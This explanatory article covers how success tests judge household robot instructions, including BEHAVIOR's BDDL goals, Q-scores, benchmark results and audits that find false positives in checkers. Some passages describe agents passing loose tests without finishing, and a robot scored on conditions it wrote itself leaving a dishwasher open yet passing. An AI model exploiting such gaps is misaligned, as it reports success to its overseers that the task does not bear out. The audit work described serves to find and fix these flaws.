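# Robot instructions with many acceptable outcomes, and how to judge whether they were carried out

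## What an instruction such as "set the table" leaves open

Instruction following is the part of robotics and artificial intelligence in which people give machines tasks in ordinary language. The machine, or "agent", may be a physical robot in a kitchen or a simulated one in a computer model of a kitchen. Some instructions, such as "press the red button", fix the result almost completely, but most household instructions don't. A person who says "set the table" hasn't specified which chairs or forks to use, or how many centimetres from the edge to put the forks, and would be content with any of an enormous number of results. Whoever builds the agent still has to decide whether a given result counts. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* (Luketina, Nardelli and colleagues, 2019), applying instruction following more broadly requires an automatic way to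 evaluate whether the agent completed the task.

### States, tests and rewards

A state s is a complete description of the scene at one moment, including where every plate, fork and chair is, which way up each one is, and whether the drawer is open. The goal set Γ(c) contains every state that would count as having carried out the instruction c. Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues use this notation in *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* (2018). They add that the people training an agent typically don't know this set.

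A success test is a rule that takes an instruction c and a state s and returns "done" or "not done". A perfect test returns "done" exactly when s belongs to Γ(c). Real tests sometimes return "done" for a state outside Γ(c), such as a table with both forks at one place, which is a false positive. They also produce false negatives by returning "not done" for a state inside Γ(c), such as a well-set table whose plates sit slightly further from the edge than the programmer had in mind.

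The final state is sometimes not enough to judge whether an instruction was carried out. If the instruction was to bring in the soup without spilling any, an agent that spilled half of it, mopped the floor and refilled the bowl may leave the same scene as one that spilled none. Testing such instructions requires a recording of the whole attempt. For "set the table", the end result is most of what matters, so it is an easier case to start with.

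Success tests serve for grading finished agents, and they also serve for training them. In reinforcement learning an agent acts and receives a number, the reward, after each step. The training procedure then adjusts the agent's policy, the learned rule by which it chooses its next action, so that it collects more reward. In the standard form that Luketina and colleagues give, training maximises the expected value of

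r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward after the first step and γ is a number below 1, so that later rewards count for less. Suppose the agent gets a single reward of 1 when the success test first returns "done", and the attempt ends there. With γ = 0.99, finishing at step 10 is worth about 0.91 and finishing at step 30 about 0.75. Training therefore favours policies that reach an accepted state quickly. Nothing in the formula refers to what the speaker wanted, except through the test.

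When nobody can program a suitable test, researchers often train a reward model, a learned function that scores how well the agent's behaviour satisfies the instruction. These models make the same two kinds of error, which can be harder to find because there is no written rule to check.

How accurately a test can judge the result also depends heavily on whether the agent is simulated or physical. A simulator computes its scene from stored numbers, so a test can look up the exact position of every fork. A real robot has to estimate the state of the scene from cameras, joint readings and perhaps touch sensors, so the same rule is applied to less accurate information.

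### Counting the acceptable tables

The number of acceptable results is not what makes a success test hard to write, as a small example shows.

Take a table with four possible seats, and an agent that has two plates, two forks and two knives and must set the table for two. A grid divides the table top into 200 spots, each with room for one item. At every seat, five spots would do for the plate, five others for the fork and another five for the knife. There are six ways to choose two seats out of four. The two plates can go to the two chosen seats in two ways, and so can the forks and the knives, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 assignments. Each of the six items then has five acceptable spots. The number of valid arrangements is

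6 × 8 × 5⁶ = 750,000.

The number of ways to lay six items on 200 spots, good and bad together, is 200 × 199 × 198 × 197 × 196 × 195, or about 5.9 × 10¹³. Roughly one arrangement in 79 million is valid. (One might object to counting two identical plates as different. If the items of each kind are interchangeable, both totals shrink by a factor of eight and the proportion stays the same.)

The rule for recognising a good table is short, but the small proportion of random layouts that are good still matters for training and for errors in testing. An agent that tried one random layout per second would take about two and a half years on average to reach its first success. A test that wrongly passed only one random layout in a million would still pass about 79 bad tables for every good one.

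```
laid(seat):  exactly one plate on the seat's plate spots,
             exactly one fork on its fork spots, and
             exactly one knife on its knife spots
done:        laid(seat) holds for exactly two of the four seats
```

These lines accept all 750,000 valid arrangements and no others, without listing them. If the grid were ten times finer, with 2,000 spots and fifty acceptable ones per item, there would be 750 billion valid arrangements, but the rule would be the same.

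Larger examples also support this. Bahdanau and colleagues built a grid world of coloured blocks in which 36 instructions, including one to build an L-like shape, cover 390 million correct states, and they concede that they could in theory have programmed a reward function. *Set It Up* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes whole dining tables, bookshelves and bedrooms by combining 48 spatial relations, such as "left of" or "near the front edge". Each relation has a simple geometric definition, so a program can check whether it holds.

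### Winograd's blocks

The idea that one short description can stand for many states is more than fifty years old. At MIT, Terry Winograd wrote SHRDLU, a program that took typed English commands for a simulated robot arm and a table of toy blocks, pyramids and a box. At the outset of *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program*, Winograd (1971) takes the view that a program needs some grasp of what people are talking about before it can handle their sentences sensibly. He therefore gave the program a detailed model of its small world.

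*A Procedural Model of Language Understanding* (Winograd, 1973) describes a program that stored its scene as a list of exact facts, such as "B1 is a block," "B1 is red" and "B1 supports B2." The program turned each English description into a small procedure that ran over those facts. The procedure for "a red cube which supports a pyramid" searches the scene for such a cube, and when restricted to one object, it tests whether that object fits. In the published dialogue, the user defines a "steeple" as a stack containing two green cubes and a pyramid. That one sentence gave the program a success test, which it first used to report that the scene held no steeples, and enough information to then plan and build one.

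This worked because Winograd had picked "a tiny bit of the world to talk about", in which every fact that could matter was already on the list. In a kitchen, facts that aren't on the list can matter, and what goes wrong there has little to do with the number of goal states.

### Five obstacles that remain

Some instructions are ambiguous in the strict sense that they have several readings. In one of Winograd's examples, "pick up" applied to one block means grasp it and lift it, while "pick up all of your toys" means put them away in the box. The two readings have separate goal sets, so a test for one is useless for the other. Winograd's program SHRDLU chose between them by checking whether the object was singular or plural. When the user asked how many things were "on top of" green cubes, no such check settled the meaning, so the program printed a question offering two readings, directly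 on the surface or anywhere above. Bahdanau and colleagues had a similar problem with "above" in their grid world, where a block in the top right corner could be read as above one in the bottom left. They decided, arbitrarily by their own account, that only the square immediately above would count.

Ambiguity is easy to confuse with underspecification, where an instruction has one reading but leaves details open. In a kitchen with three cups, "Bring me a cup" has a single goal set, which includes success with any of the three, so a test that accepts any cup is correct. "Bring me the cup" has three candidate goal sets, one for each cup the speaker might mean, so the same test produces false positives. SHRDLU handled the two cases differently. When told to grasp "the pyramid" in a scene with three, it replied that it didn't understand which one was meant. When told to stack up two red blocks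 and "either a green cube or a pyramid", it chose a green cube and proceeded without asking.

The research literature does not use the word "ambiguous" consistently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) treats "one of my sisters" as perfectly clear in meaning, though it doesn't specify which sister. *AmbiK* (2025), a collection of kitchen tasks for testing robot planners, counts an instruction as ambiguous whenever some step of the plan allows several choices and a wrong one may have undesirable consequences. That definition covers almost everything in this section. *3D Instruction Ambiguity Detection* (2026) aims to include only cases that stop an agent from acting correctly and to exclude "acceptable vagueness", yet it classes "the large chair" as ambiguous, where the problem is at least partly that "large" has no fixed limit. In *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Ambiguity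 in Human-Robot Interaction*, Sun, Weber and colleagues (2026) say this inconsistency makes studies hard to compare. They are right, because a success rate on "ambiguous instructions" is hard to interpret without knowing what the study counted as ambiguous.

The second obstacle is the lack of an agreed threshold. Sun and colleagues give the example "clean this table thoroughly". Even if everyone knows which table is meant and what cleaning is, nobody can say how many crumbs are too many. The instruction is vague, in that it has one reading but no agreed boundary. Égré (2026), in *Vagueness*, models the word "tall" as "having a height above t", where t is left open and varies. If t follows a normal distribution with a mean of 180 cm and a standard deviation of 5 cm, a man of 180 cm has a 50% chance of counting as tall and a man of 185 cm about 84%. One could model crumbs on a table the same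 way. A success test has to set a fixed cutoff, say ten crumbs, and careful people will then disagree with some of its verdicts without anyone having made a mistake. Near the boundary, the rates of false positives and false negatives depend on whose threshold one takes as the truth. The mathematician Émile Borel, whom Égré quotes, thought in 1907 that questions about when grains become a heap were "badly put, if one requires a yes or no answer", as a success test does. "Clean" also has several dimensions (crumbs, smears, smell), and people weigh them differently.

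Égré treats vagueness in words as a form of ambiguity, since one vague word corresponds to many precise ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the two, which is useful for someone writing a test because they have different remedies. A robot can resolve an ambiguity by asking whether "pick up the toys" means lift them or put them away, but asking whether the speaker meant ten crumbs or eleven doesn't help with vagueness.

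Which arrangements are acceptable also depends on the person and the occasion. The test instructions in *Set It Up!* (2024), the conference version of the paper by Xu and colleagues, include a table for two where one diner is left-handed. Suppose this guest insists on having the fork and knife swapped, wherever the seat. In the example above, the number of valid arrangements doubles to 1.5 million, since either of the two chosen seats may be the reversed one. The new goal set shares no arrangements with the old, so a test that was correct before would now reject every good table and accept 750,000 bad ones. At home the speaker may well say only "set the table" in both cases, because everyone in the family knows who is coming. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a similar example in filet mignon, which a customer expects cooked in a restaurant and raw at the butcher's, though the order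 need not mention either. In these troublesome cases of underspecification, the speaker leaves out the detail because the hearer should already know it, whereas the exact spot for the fork is left out because any of the five will do. The notation Γ(c) hides this difference, since it makes the goal set look as if it depended on the words alone.

Exceptions that nobody lists in advance are harder to specify. *The Limits of Expressibility* (Recanati, 2002) sets out an argument by the philosopher John Searle, who asks what would count as obeying an order to cut a cake. Running over it with a lawnmower would not, even though "cut" has its ordinary literal meaning and the cake ends up cut. No one who gives the order thinks to rule out lawnmowers. Searle claims that every utterance rests on an indefinite number of such background assumptions, and that spelling one out brings in more, because the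 added words need interpreting too. For example, a table with dirty plates satisfies the rule for the two-person table. If the rule also requires clean plates, someone has to decide whether a plate that the robot wiped with the floor cloth counts as clean.

How much this should worry a builder is debatable. Searle had earlier defended the principle that a speaker can say anything they can mean, which would suggest that a long enough test could cover everything. Recanati argues that this principle, taken at face value, is incompatible with Searle's later findings about background assumptions, though Searle denied the conflict. A builder can avoid part of the dispute, since a test only has to cover states the agent can bring about. SHRDLU could not break or dirty a block, so no test in its world had to mention breakage or dirt, but this defence weakens as an agent learns to do more.

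Finally, a condition may be clear even though the test cannot measure it. Sun and colleagues describe a robot that has to pick up a toy car from under the table when the car is out of its view. The instruction is clear, but the robot lacks information. They call this uncertainty, which they distinguish from ambiguity and vagueness. The robot can look for the car by moving, but a camera may never show, from any position, whether a shiny plate still has a film of grease on it. Simulation removes the problem only for properties that somebody chose to simulate. If the stored state contains positions and colours but no grease, even exact access to it cannot show whether the plates are clean.

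### The same difficulty in agents that learn

By 2017 and 2018, several groups had trained agents by reward to follow simple language-like instructions in two- and three-dimensional worlds. The agents learned how to carry out the instructions, but people still had to program how to judge whether they had succeeded. Bahdanau and colleagues point out that deciding when to give the reward required "a full interpreter of the instruction language" in each case, meaning a program that could check any permitted instruction against any state of the environment. Winograd's earlier interpreter for the blocks world had a different purpose, which was to let a program act on commands.

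Bahdanau and colleagues think such an interpreter is feasible for an instruction like the one about the L-like shape, though it would typically take a great deal of work. For natural language in general, which is often ambiguous and underspecified, they think it would require solving fundamental problems of language understanding, and they suggest that programming the rewards may be as hard as programming a computer to interpret language directly. An earlier workshop version, *Jointly Learning "What" and "How" from Instructions and Goal-States*, says that specifying a reward function "can be difficult or impossible" when instructions are underspecified or somewhat ambiguous. They proposed learning the reward model from examples of finished work instead. The programmer then doesn't have to write the rule, but whoever supplies the examples must still decide what counts as an L, or as a clean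 table, and for whom.

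## Writing the success test as logical conditions

When an agent is tested on a fixed list of instructions, a person can translate each instruction into a formal goal once, and the computer then only has to check that goal against the state of a simulated house. The test doesn't need a program that can interpret every possible instruction. Srivastava, Li and colleagues (2021) did this in *BEHAVIOR* for 100 household activities, including picking up toys, polishing silver and packing lunches.

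The benchmark's activities come from the American Time Use Survey, which covers more than 2,200 things Americans spend time on. The benchmark excludes activities that involve other people or animals, or that need heavy simulation of fluids and flexible materials. It is therefore a sample of the chores a simulator could represent in 2021, and is probably easier to write tests for than housework in general.

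### How BDDL states a goal

Srivastava and colleagues define an activity as two sets of states: those in which it may begin and those in which it counts as finished, called the goal set Γ(c). They describe both sets in BDDL, the BEHAVIOR Domain Definition Language, which is built from predicates. Some predicates concern a single object, such as cooked(apple), and others relate two objects, such as ontop(apple, table). To evaluate cooked(apple), the simulator looks up the apple's thermal data.

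A vague word like "stained" needs a cutoff, and whoever programs the predicate sets it. Everyone who writes that the bathtub must not be stained then uses the same limit on specks.

An author combines predicates with "and", "or", "not", "if" and "if and only if", and can apply them to categories of objects with "for all" and "there exists". The order of "for all" and "there exists" affects the meaning. "For every toy there exists a box that it is inside" allows the toys to be in different boxes, whereas "there exists a box that every toy is inside" requires them all to be in the same box. The English instruction "put the toys in a box" could mean either.

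BDDL also has three quantifiers that are not standard in logic, added so that people without training in logic could write the definitions. With for_n, a condition must hold for at least n objects of a category, for example at least three clean mugs. With for_pairs, the objects of two categories must be able to be matched one to one so that the condition holds for every pair and at least one category has no objects left over. With for_n_pairs, at least n such pairs are enough.

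Pairing is useful because "for every hamburger there exists a basket that it is inside" is true even when four hamburgers are all in the same basket. If there are four baskets, for_pairs instead requires a hamburger in each. A fifth hamburger could be anywhere, since every basket would already be paired.

### The "packing lunches" definition, line by line

Srivastava and colleagues print two definitions in full, one of which is for packing lunches. In BDDL, each object has a label such as water.n.06_1, where the first part identifies a dictionary sense of the word and the last number identifies a particular object. Here is the definition with the labels put into plain English.

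```
objects  a hamburger, an apple, water, a basket,
         a countertop, a refrigerator, a shelf

start    the water is on the countertop
         the apple is inside the refrigerator
         the hamburger is inside the refrigerator
         the basket is on the countertop
         the countertop, refrigerator and shelf are in the kitchen

goal     one hamburger-basket pair: the hamburger is inside the basket
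         one basket-water pair:     the water is inside the basket
         one basket-apple pair:     the apple is inside the basket
         the basket is on the countertop
```

The object lines list what the scene must contain. The start lines specify where the simulator places things, which it can do in many different kitchens, with different models of apple and basket. The shelf has to be in the kitchen but is not part of the goal.

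The first three goal lines use for_n_pairs. Because there is only one basket and one of each item, they require the hamburger, the water and the apple to be inside the basket. The last line requires the basket to be on the countertop, where it started. An agent may carry the basket to the refrigerator and fill it there, as long as it brings the basket back.

Any arrangement inside the basket is acceptable, so the goal set is enormous, as it was for the two-person table. It also includes some results that many people would object to, because the definition doesn't require the refrigerator door to be shut or the hamburger to be wrapped. The definition also covers only one lunch, though the paper gives "packing four lunches" as an example of how this activity's name was reworded for the people writing definitions.

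If the definition is extended to more lunches, the number of pairs in each line has to change too. With two baskets and two of each item, "one pair" in each line would accept a hamburger in one basket and an apple and water in the other, because the program checks the lines separately. Neither basket would hold a complete lunch. Writing "two pairs" in each line would require each basket to hold one of each item.

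### From a goal to a score

To measure progress, the program expands the goal into a list of alternatives, each a plain set of conditions on particular objects. The paper calls this "flattening". The goal is met when every condition in at least one alternative is true.

With three toys and two boxes, if every toy must be in a box, each toy has two options, so the expansion has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 alternatives with three conditions each. If all the toys must be in the same box, there are two alternatives, also with three conditions each. The "activity volume" is the number of conditions in the shortest alternative, which is three in both cases. It depends on the scene as well as the definition, since either goal would have a volume of 100 with 100 toys.

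The number of alternatives can grow quickly. If "packing lunches" had four baskets and four of each item, there would be 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to match the hamburgers with the baskets, and as many for the apples and for the waters, giving 24³ = 13,824 alternatives. Each would contain 16 conditions, 12 for the items and 4 for the baskets.

Across the 100 activities, volumes run from 1 to 25. Srivastava and colleagues recorded 500 demonstrations by people in virtual reality and found that volume predicted how long an activity took (R² = 0.826). The exceptions were mostly activities such as vacuuming a floor, where a single condition can take a long time to meet.

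The Q-score is the partial credit that an agent gets for a state. For each alternative, the program divides the number of true conditions by the total number of conditions, and the Q-score is the largest of these fractions:

Q = max over alternatives of (true conditions ÷ all conditions)

Suppose the agent has put two toys in box A and one in box B. If each toy can go in either box, one of the eight alternatives is completely true, so Q = 1. If the toys must be together, two of the three conditions are true in the alternative for box A, and one is true in the alternative for box B. Q is the larger fraction, 2/3, so the activity isn't finished.

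The single lunch has only one alternative, with four conditions. An agent that packs the hamburger and the water but leaves the apple in the refrigerator scores Q = 3/4. An agent that packs all three but leaves the basket on the floor also scores 3/4, because every condition counts equally. An agent that never moves scores 1/4, because the basket starts on the countertop. A low Q-score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the agent would have scored by doing nothing.

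### Who wrote the definitions

The researchers hired freelancers in the United States through Upwork to write the definitions, because they did not want their own ideas of housework to shape the benchmark. The freelancers wrote two definitions for each activity, or 200 in all. They earned $15 per definition, or roughly $20 to $30 an hour, so each definition took about 30 to 45 minutes. The whole set cost only about $3,000 in wages.

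A freelancer first chose rooms and furniture, then picked smaller objects from a list compiled mainly from wikiHow articles about the activity. The freelancer then built the start and goal conditions by joining coloured blocks on the screen, which the software translated into BDDL. The software offered "cooked" only for things that can be cooked, and it ruled out self-contradictory goals. A "check feasibility" button tested whether the drafted scene could be set up in up to three simulated homes and returned the results.

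These safeguards kept out broken definitions but also limited what people could specify. If a freelancer thought a packed lunch needed a napkin folded a certain way, the software had no block for it. The definitions therefore include only those things that people considered important about a chore and that the simulator could measure.

### Two definitions of one activity

The other definition Srivastava and colleagues print is for serving hors d'oeuvres. The scene starts with two trays on a countertop, two sausages in the oven and two cherries in the refrigerator. The goal requires one tray to hold both sausages and no cherries, and the other to hold both cherries. Neither tray has to leave the countertop, so the agent can meet the goal without taking food to anyone.

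The paper doesn't show the second freelancer's version of either activity, so an invented one has to stand in for it here. A different host might want each guest to find some of everything on the nearest tray, and would write:

```
for_pairs (sausage, tray):  the sausage is on the tray
for_pairs (cherry, tray):   the cherry is on the tray
```

Each tray would then hold one sausage and one cherry. Both definitions are reasonable readings of "serve the hors d'oeuvres" and use the same objects and predicate, but no state satisfies both. An agent that sorts the food exactly as the first host wants has Q = 1 under the printed definition but Q = 1/2 under the invented one, because only one sausage and one cherry can count towards any matching with the trays.

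The two hosts disagree about what the task is. If they disagreed only about a cutoff, their goal sets would mostly overlap.

### How well agents do now

Agents could do almost nothing on the benchmark when it came out. Srivastava and colleagues trained two standard reinforcement-learning methods on the 12 simplest activities. With realistic movement and only the robot's own sensors, the agents scored Q = 0 on every one. Most failed even when they started one second away from a finished state that a person had reached.

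The benchmark has since grown to 1,000 activities, and its organisers now run a contest, which used 50 of them in 2025. According to the BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard*, the winning team, Robot Learning Collective, scored 0.2605 on the public test scenes and 0.2599 on scenes the organisers kept private. It fully completed the task in 11.2% of its attempts on the public scenes and 12.4% on the private ones.

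The 2026 contest closed to entries on 16 October. It had 100 tasks and cut the time limit from twice the average human time to one and a half times. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that came second, under the team name IF1001, and reproduces the official private results for the top six.

| Team | Private Q-score | Attempts fully completed |
|---|---|---|
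| The North Star | 0.683 | 48.2% |
| IF1001 | 0.615 | 41.2% |
| Cyber | 0.596 | 39.6% |
| Anyverse | 0.498 | 32.0% |
| Autolab | 0.495 | 30.9% |
| XYRobot | 0.484 | 28.9% |

This is a large improvement in one year, and the new tasks don't explain it. On the 50 tasks from 2025, He and colleagues scored 0.588 on the public scenes, more than twice the earlier winner's result, and with less time. General-purpose language models have also become useful here. The same paper cites a system in which GPT-6-Astra controlled the robot and completed 37% of the 100 tasks with one attempt at each, though it used an average of more than 70 million tokens per task.

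All of these agents have a harder task than checking whether they succeeded. The BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Evaluation and Rules* limits a 2026 entry to colour images, depth images and readings from the robot's own body, while the test uses the simulator's exact state.

*Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a higher public score than IF1001's. Its system combines a policy that controls the robot with a language model that watches for failures and suggests corrections. The system scored 0.6411 on the 100 public tasks and fully completed 45.4% of 1,000 attempts. On the private test, where it was entered as Anyverse, it scored 0.4975 and completed 32.05% of attempts.

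Liang and colleagues explain that a memory limit forced them to replace the 27-billion-parameter model that supervised the robot with a 2-billion-parameter one. This may not fully explain their lower private scores. Without any supervising model, their set of specialised policies scored 0.604 on the public tasks, while the unsupervised system they entered in the private test, as Autolab, scored 0.495. Unless the memory limit also made them submit weaker policies, something else lowered the private scores. One possible cause is selection, since they chose the public results from a larger collection of evaluation records.

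He and colleagues illustrate how much selecting the best results can raise a score. Their system averaged 0.613 over three rounds on the public scenes, close to its private score. Taking the best result for each task from all their past evaluations raised the score to 0.738, and taking the best for each individual scene raised it to 0.891, with 79.5% of attempts completed. The private scores are therefore the better guide to what these agents can do.

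### Nearly tidy bathrooms

In the per-task results of Liang and colleagues, the agent averaged a Q-score of 0.700 for tidying a bathroom but finished the job in only 2 of 10 attempts. The two complete attempts scored 1 each, so the other eight averaged 0.625. In each of those eight, at least one condition in the task's definition was still unmet, so someone who read only the Q-score might overestimate how often the bathroom ended up tidy.

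We would expect a gap of about this size from simple arithmetic. If a task has four conditions and the agent meets each with probability 0.7, independently of the others, the expected Q-score is 0.7, but the chance of meeting all four is 0.7⁴, or about 24%. With eight conditions, it would be under 6%. Real conditions aren't independent, since an agent that drops the soap may also run out of time for the towels, but longer lists will generally be harder to complete at a given Q-score.

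The gap between average score and completion rate is wider on other tasks. The same agent averaged 0.838 at storing food but finished only one of ten attempts, and it averaged 0.650 at assembling gift baskets without finishing any. He and colleagues report Q-scores between 0.65 and 0.70 for setting the table over three rounds of ten attempts, with two or three complete tables in each round. A goal with a single condition has no such gap because it allows no partial credit.

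The choice of measure can also change which agent looks best. On the public scenes of the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, the team SimpleAI Robot completed 14.0% of its attempts, more than the winner's 11.2%, but its Q-score was lower, at 0.194. On the private scenes, the winner was ahead on both measures. The challenge ranks by Q-score because its organizers consider partial credit a smoother and more reliable way to compare policies than counting complete successes.

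That was a sensible choice when most agents completed almost nothing, because a table of zeros would not have shown which approach was working. It is harder to justify now that the leading agent completes nearly half its attempts. The Q-score still helps developers see how far an agent got, but the completion rate is the relevant measure of whether the agent carried out the instruction, since Γ(c) contains only finished states.

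### Goal conditions written by language models

Paying people to write 200 definitions is affordable, but 100,000 would cost too much. For PARTNR, a benchmark released in 2024, Meta used language models to write about 100,000 household tasks for a simulated person and robot working together. The models also drafted the programs that check the results, and Meta used simulation to catch tasks that were impossible in a given house.

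In more recent work, models infer the goal from what someone says in a particular situation. *TASKGROUND* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a grandmother who tells her robot that rain is coming into the office and that her grandson is about to call, and asks it to get her cup and the small table ready. She doesn't mention the window, but according to the paper, the robot should infer four goal conditions: the window is closed, the table is clean, the cup is clean, and the cup is on the table.

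The TaskGround system first gives a language model an inventory of the whole house and has it pick out the objects that matter. The model then turns the request into an ordered list of goals. A separate module uses fixed rules about housework to fill in missing steps, and another program converts the finished list into actions such as walking to the window and closing it. In one example, the model's list required the dirty cup to be inside the dishwasher and the dishwasher to be switched on, and the module added the missing condition that the dishwasher be closed.

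Li and colleagues built FullHome, a set of 400 human-checked tasks, to evaluate TaskGround. The agent sees the house and the request, but not the goal conditions used to grade it. Some tasks also have ordering constraints, so the test has to check the whole sequence of states. A BDDL goal can't express these constraints because it describes only the final state. Li and colleagues report that TaskGround made Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that can run locally, competitive with GPT-5 when GPT-5 received the whole scene at once, and that it needed up to 18 times fewer input tokens.

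These results suggest that turning a request into explicit conditions helps an agent act. They don't show whether models can be trusted to write the success test, because people validated the conditions that decide success in FullHome. If a model wrote the conditions and a robot was scored on the same conditions it followed, a mistake in them would not show up in the score. For example, if the conditions didn't require the dishwasher to be closed, the robot could leave it open and still pass.

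Conditions written by people can also be too strict. In the grandmother's case, the paper's suggested condition requires the robot to close the window before it cleans the table. That is a good plan, but a robot that wiped the table first and shut the window a few seconds later, before any more rain came in, would violate the condition and fail, even though the grandmother would probably not mind.

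Turning everyday language into formal goals is now a research task of its own. It is one of four events in the Embodied Agent Interface Challenge at CVPR 2026, which uses tasks from two household simulators, BEHAVIOR and VirtualHome.

### The case for writing tests by hand

Hand-written tests are quick to run as well as to write. Srivastava and colleagues timed each step of their simulator in three activities. Checking the logical conditions took 0.4 to 0.6 milliseconds, while drawing the images took 5.8 to 9.3. The public evaluation by Liang and colleagues ran for about 15.1 million steps. Checking all of them at half a millisecond each would take about two hours of computing, while a person watching the same attempts at normal speed would need about 140.

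Logical conditions are also repeatable, because the same definition applied to the same state always gives the same verdict. Two laboratories can therefore compare their agents knowing that both were judged by the same standard. A single definition works even for a kitchen its author never saw, because it refers to categories of objects rather than positions in a particular room.

Perhaps the most important advantage of logical conditions is that anyone can read them. A reader can quickly see that the test for "packing lunches" has no condition for the refrigerator door, and an author who cares about the door can add one. A learned reward model has no list of conditions to read or extend. A readable test can still be wrong, and audits of success checkers have found incorrect verdicts.

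BDDL allows any number of definitions of a chore, so anyone who disagrees with the existing ones can write another. This is how Srivastava and colleagues answer the usual objection that the conditions are only one person's opinion of what the chore involves. They accept that household activities are subjective and depend on the situation, but argue that BDDL makes this subjectivity explicit, while other benchmarks leave it hidden in a single fixed goal.

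This is a good answer to the objection that the benchmark imposes its makers' taste, but it does not settle which definition to use when judging whether an agent succeeded. If the test accepts a state that satisfies any of the definitions, it returns "done" even when a host who wanted mixed trays gets sorted ones. In the hors d'oeuvres example, no state can pass a test that requires all of them.

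The BEHAVIOR Challenge (2025) kept one set of definitions fixed throughout the evaluation and allowed entrants to use them, so entrants didn't have to choose among definitions themselves. That is fair to the entrants and suits a contest about whether robots can reach a known goal. But a high score is weak evidence that an agent can work out what "set the table" means to the person who said it. In a home, somebody would have to choose whose definition to use according to that household's preferences, even if the list of definitions were longer.

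## Checking a hand-written test for wrong verdicts

Researchers usually check a success test by running it on an expert demonstration, in which a person or a scripted program does the task properly. RoboTwin 2.0, a collection of simulated tasks for two-armed robots, keeps a starting scene for evaluation only if its scripted expert passes the test in that scene.

This check cannot reveal a false positive, because an expert's finished state belongs to the goal set Γ(c) and "done" is always the right verdict. A test that returned "done" for every state would pass. The check can reveal a false negative, but only for the expert's own way of doing the task. If the test's writer and the expert both assume something the instruction doesn't state, such as which way a shoe should point, the expert will pass and nobody will notice the assumption.

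Learned policies reach many states that experts never do, because they stop halfway or finish the task differently. A benchmark also typically runs the test after every step and ends the attempt at the first "done". In a 300-step attempt, a false positive at any step is therefore enough to count the attempt as a success.

*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue et al., 2026), a survey of about 150 methods for judging robots, points out that an error in a hand-written test affects the ranking of policies. It adds that benchmarks report the test's error rate far less often than the success rates it produces.

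### How SimAudit looks for errors

*Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes SimAudit, which uses language models to search for states where a test gives the wrong verdict. SimAudit works in four stages.

In the first stage, a language model reads the instruction and lists the conditions that a finished scene would have to meet. It then separately describes what the test accepts, based on the code. Separating these steps makes the code less likely to influence how the model reads the instruction. For example, one RoboTwin instruction is to place an object on a stand. The test returns "done" when the object is within 3 cm of the stand horizontally and the last command to each gripper was to open. It doesn't check the object's height or whether the object touches the stand.

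The model next proposes up to four states in which the test and a person would disagree, and predicts both verdicts for each. For the stand, it proposed that the robot might:

- hold the object above the stand and never set it down
- receive the command to open while its fingers are still closed
- set the object down off-centre but within the 3 cm
- push the stand along with the object

In the third stage, the model writes a short program to produce each state in the unmodified simulator, using the robot's own motions where possible. For the state with the object above the stand, the simulated robot picked up a computer mouse, carried it over the stand, lifted it and received the command to open its gripper. The test returned "not done" before the command and "done" one physics step after it, before the fingers had released the mouse. The attempt therefore ended as a success with the mouse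 still in the gripper, 21 cm above the stand.

Finally, a separate vision-language model reviews pictures of the scene from several cameras. Its input includes the instruction and the test's verdict, but not the code. Here it detected a mouse in mid-air and classified the task as unfinished, which made the verdict a false positive. This review is needed because the model that flags a possible error also writes the program meant to demonstrate it. That program can put an object below the table top, or report a standing bottle as lying down, and still get the predicted verdict from the test.

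Comparing the instruction with the code also uncovers false negatives. In another RoboTwin task, the instruction is to pick up two bottles, one with each arm, but the test also requires both bottles to be at the centre of the table. If the robot lifts them somewhere else, the test returns "not done" even though the robot followed the instruction. Running the test on an expert that always brings the bottles to the centre would not reveal this error.

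### What the search found

Song and colleagues audited 142 tasks from three benchmarks: RoboTwin 2.0, RoboCasa365 (kitchen tasks) and RoboDojo (robot manipulation). The model proposed the maximum of four states for every task, 568 in all, and the test returned the predicted verdict in 183 of them. After the visual review and the removal of duplicates, 61 distinct defects remained in 49 tasks: 40 false positives and 21 false negatives.

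| | RoboTwin 2.0 | RoboCasa365 | RoboDojo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a defect | 25 | 13 | 11 | 49 |
| False positives | 20 | 17 | 3 | 40 |
| False negatives | 11 | 1 | 9 | 21 |
| *Cause:* missing condition | 10 | 7 | 0 | 17 |
| *Cause:* unstated requirement | 5 | 1 | 9 | 15 |
| *Cause:* indirect signal | 15 | 0 | 1 | 16 |
| *Cause:* region too large | 0 | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| *Cause:* verdict too early | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

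Simulated success rates can be too high or too low. They tend to be too high in RoboCasa365, but the tests in RoboDojo are mostly too strict.

A condition missing from the test always produces a false positive. The test for "shake bottle" accepts a bottle that the robot has lifted 3 cm and never shaken. A requirement that the instruction doesn't state always produces false negatives, as when RoboDojo rejects a digit 8 because the robot has turned it halfway round, which makes no visible difference. RoboCasa365 counts a straw lying across the rim of a cup as inside the cup because the region it checks is too large. Many tasks in that benchmark call the same few functions for checking placement, so one loose tolerance affects all of them. A verdict can also come too early. In one RoboTwin task, a badly aligned stack of three blocks passed the test and was falling within 60 milliseconds.

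Indirect signals can cause both false passes and false failures. RoboTwin decides whether a gripper is open from the last command the gripper received, counting a command above 0.8 as open and one below 0.2 as closed. The mouse above the stand passed because the command changes before the fingers move. A robot that stands a cup on its coaster and moves away after a command of only 0.7 fails the test, even though it has let go of the cup.

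Physical robots may depend even more on indirect signals, since nobody can look up their exact state. Bedi (2026), in *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, simulated a check that used only the arm's own sensors. The check passed 500 attempts to transfer a cube, but 238 of them had failed. Bedi moved the cubes and varied their friction to cause failures, so the rate isn't typical, but it shows that joint readings may reveal little about where the cube ended up.

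### How far to trust the audit

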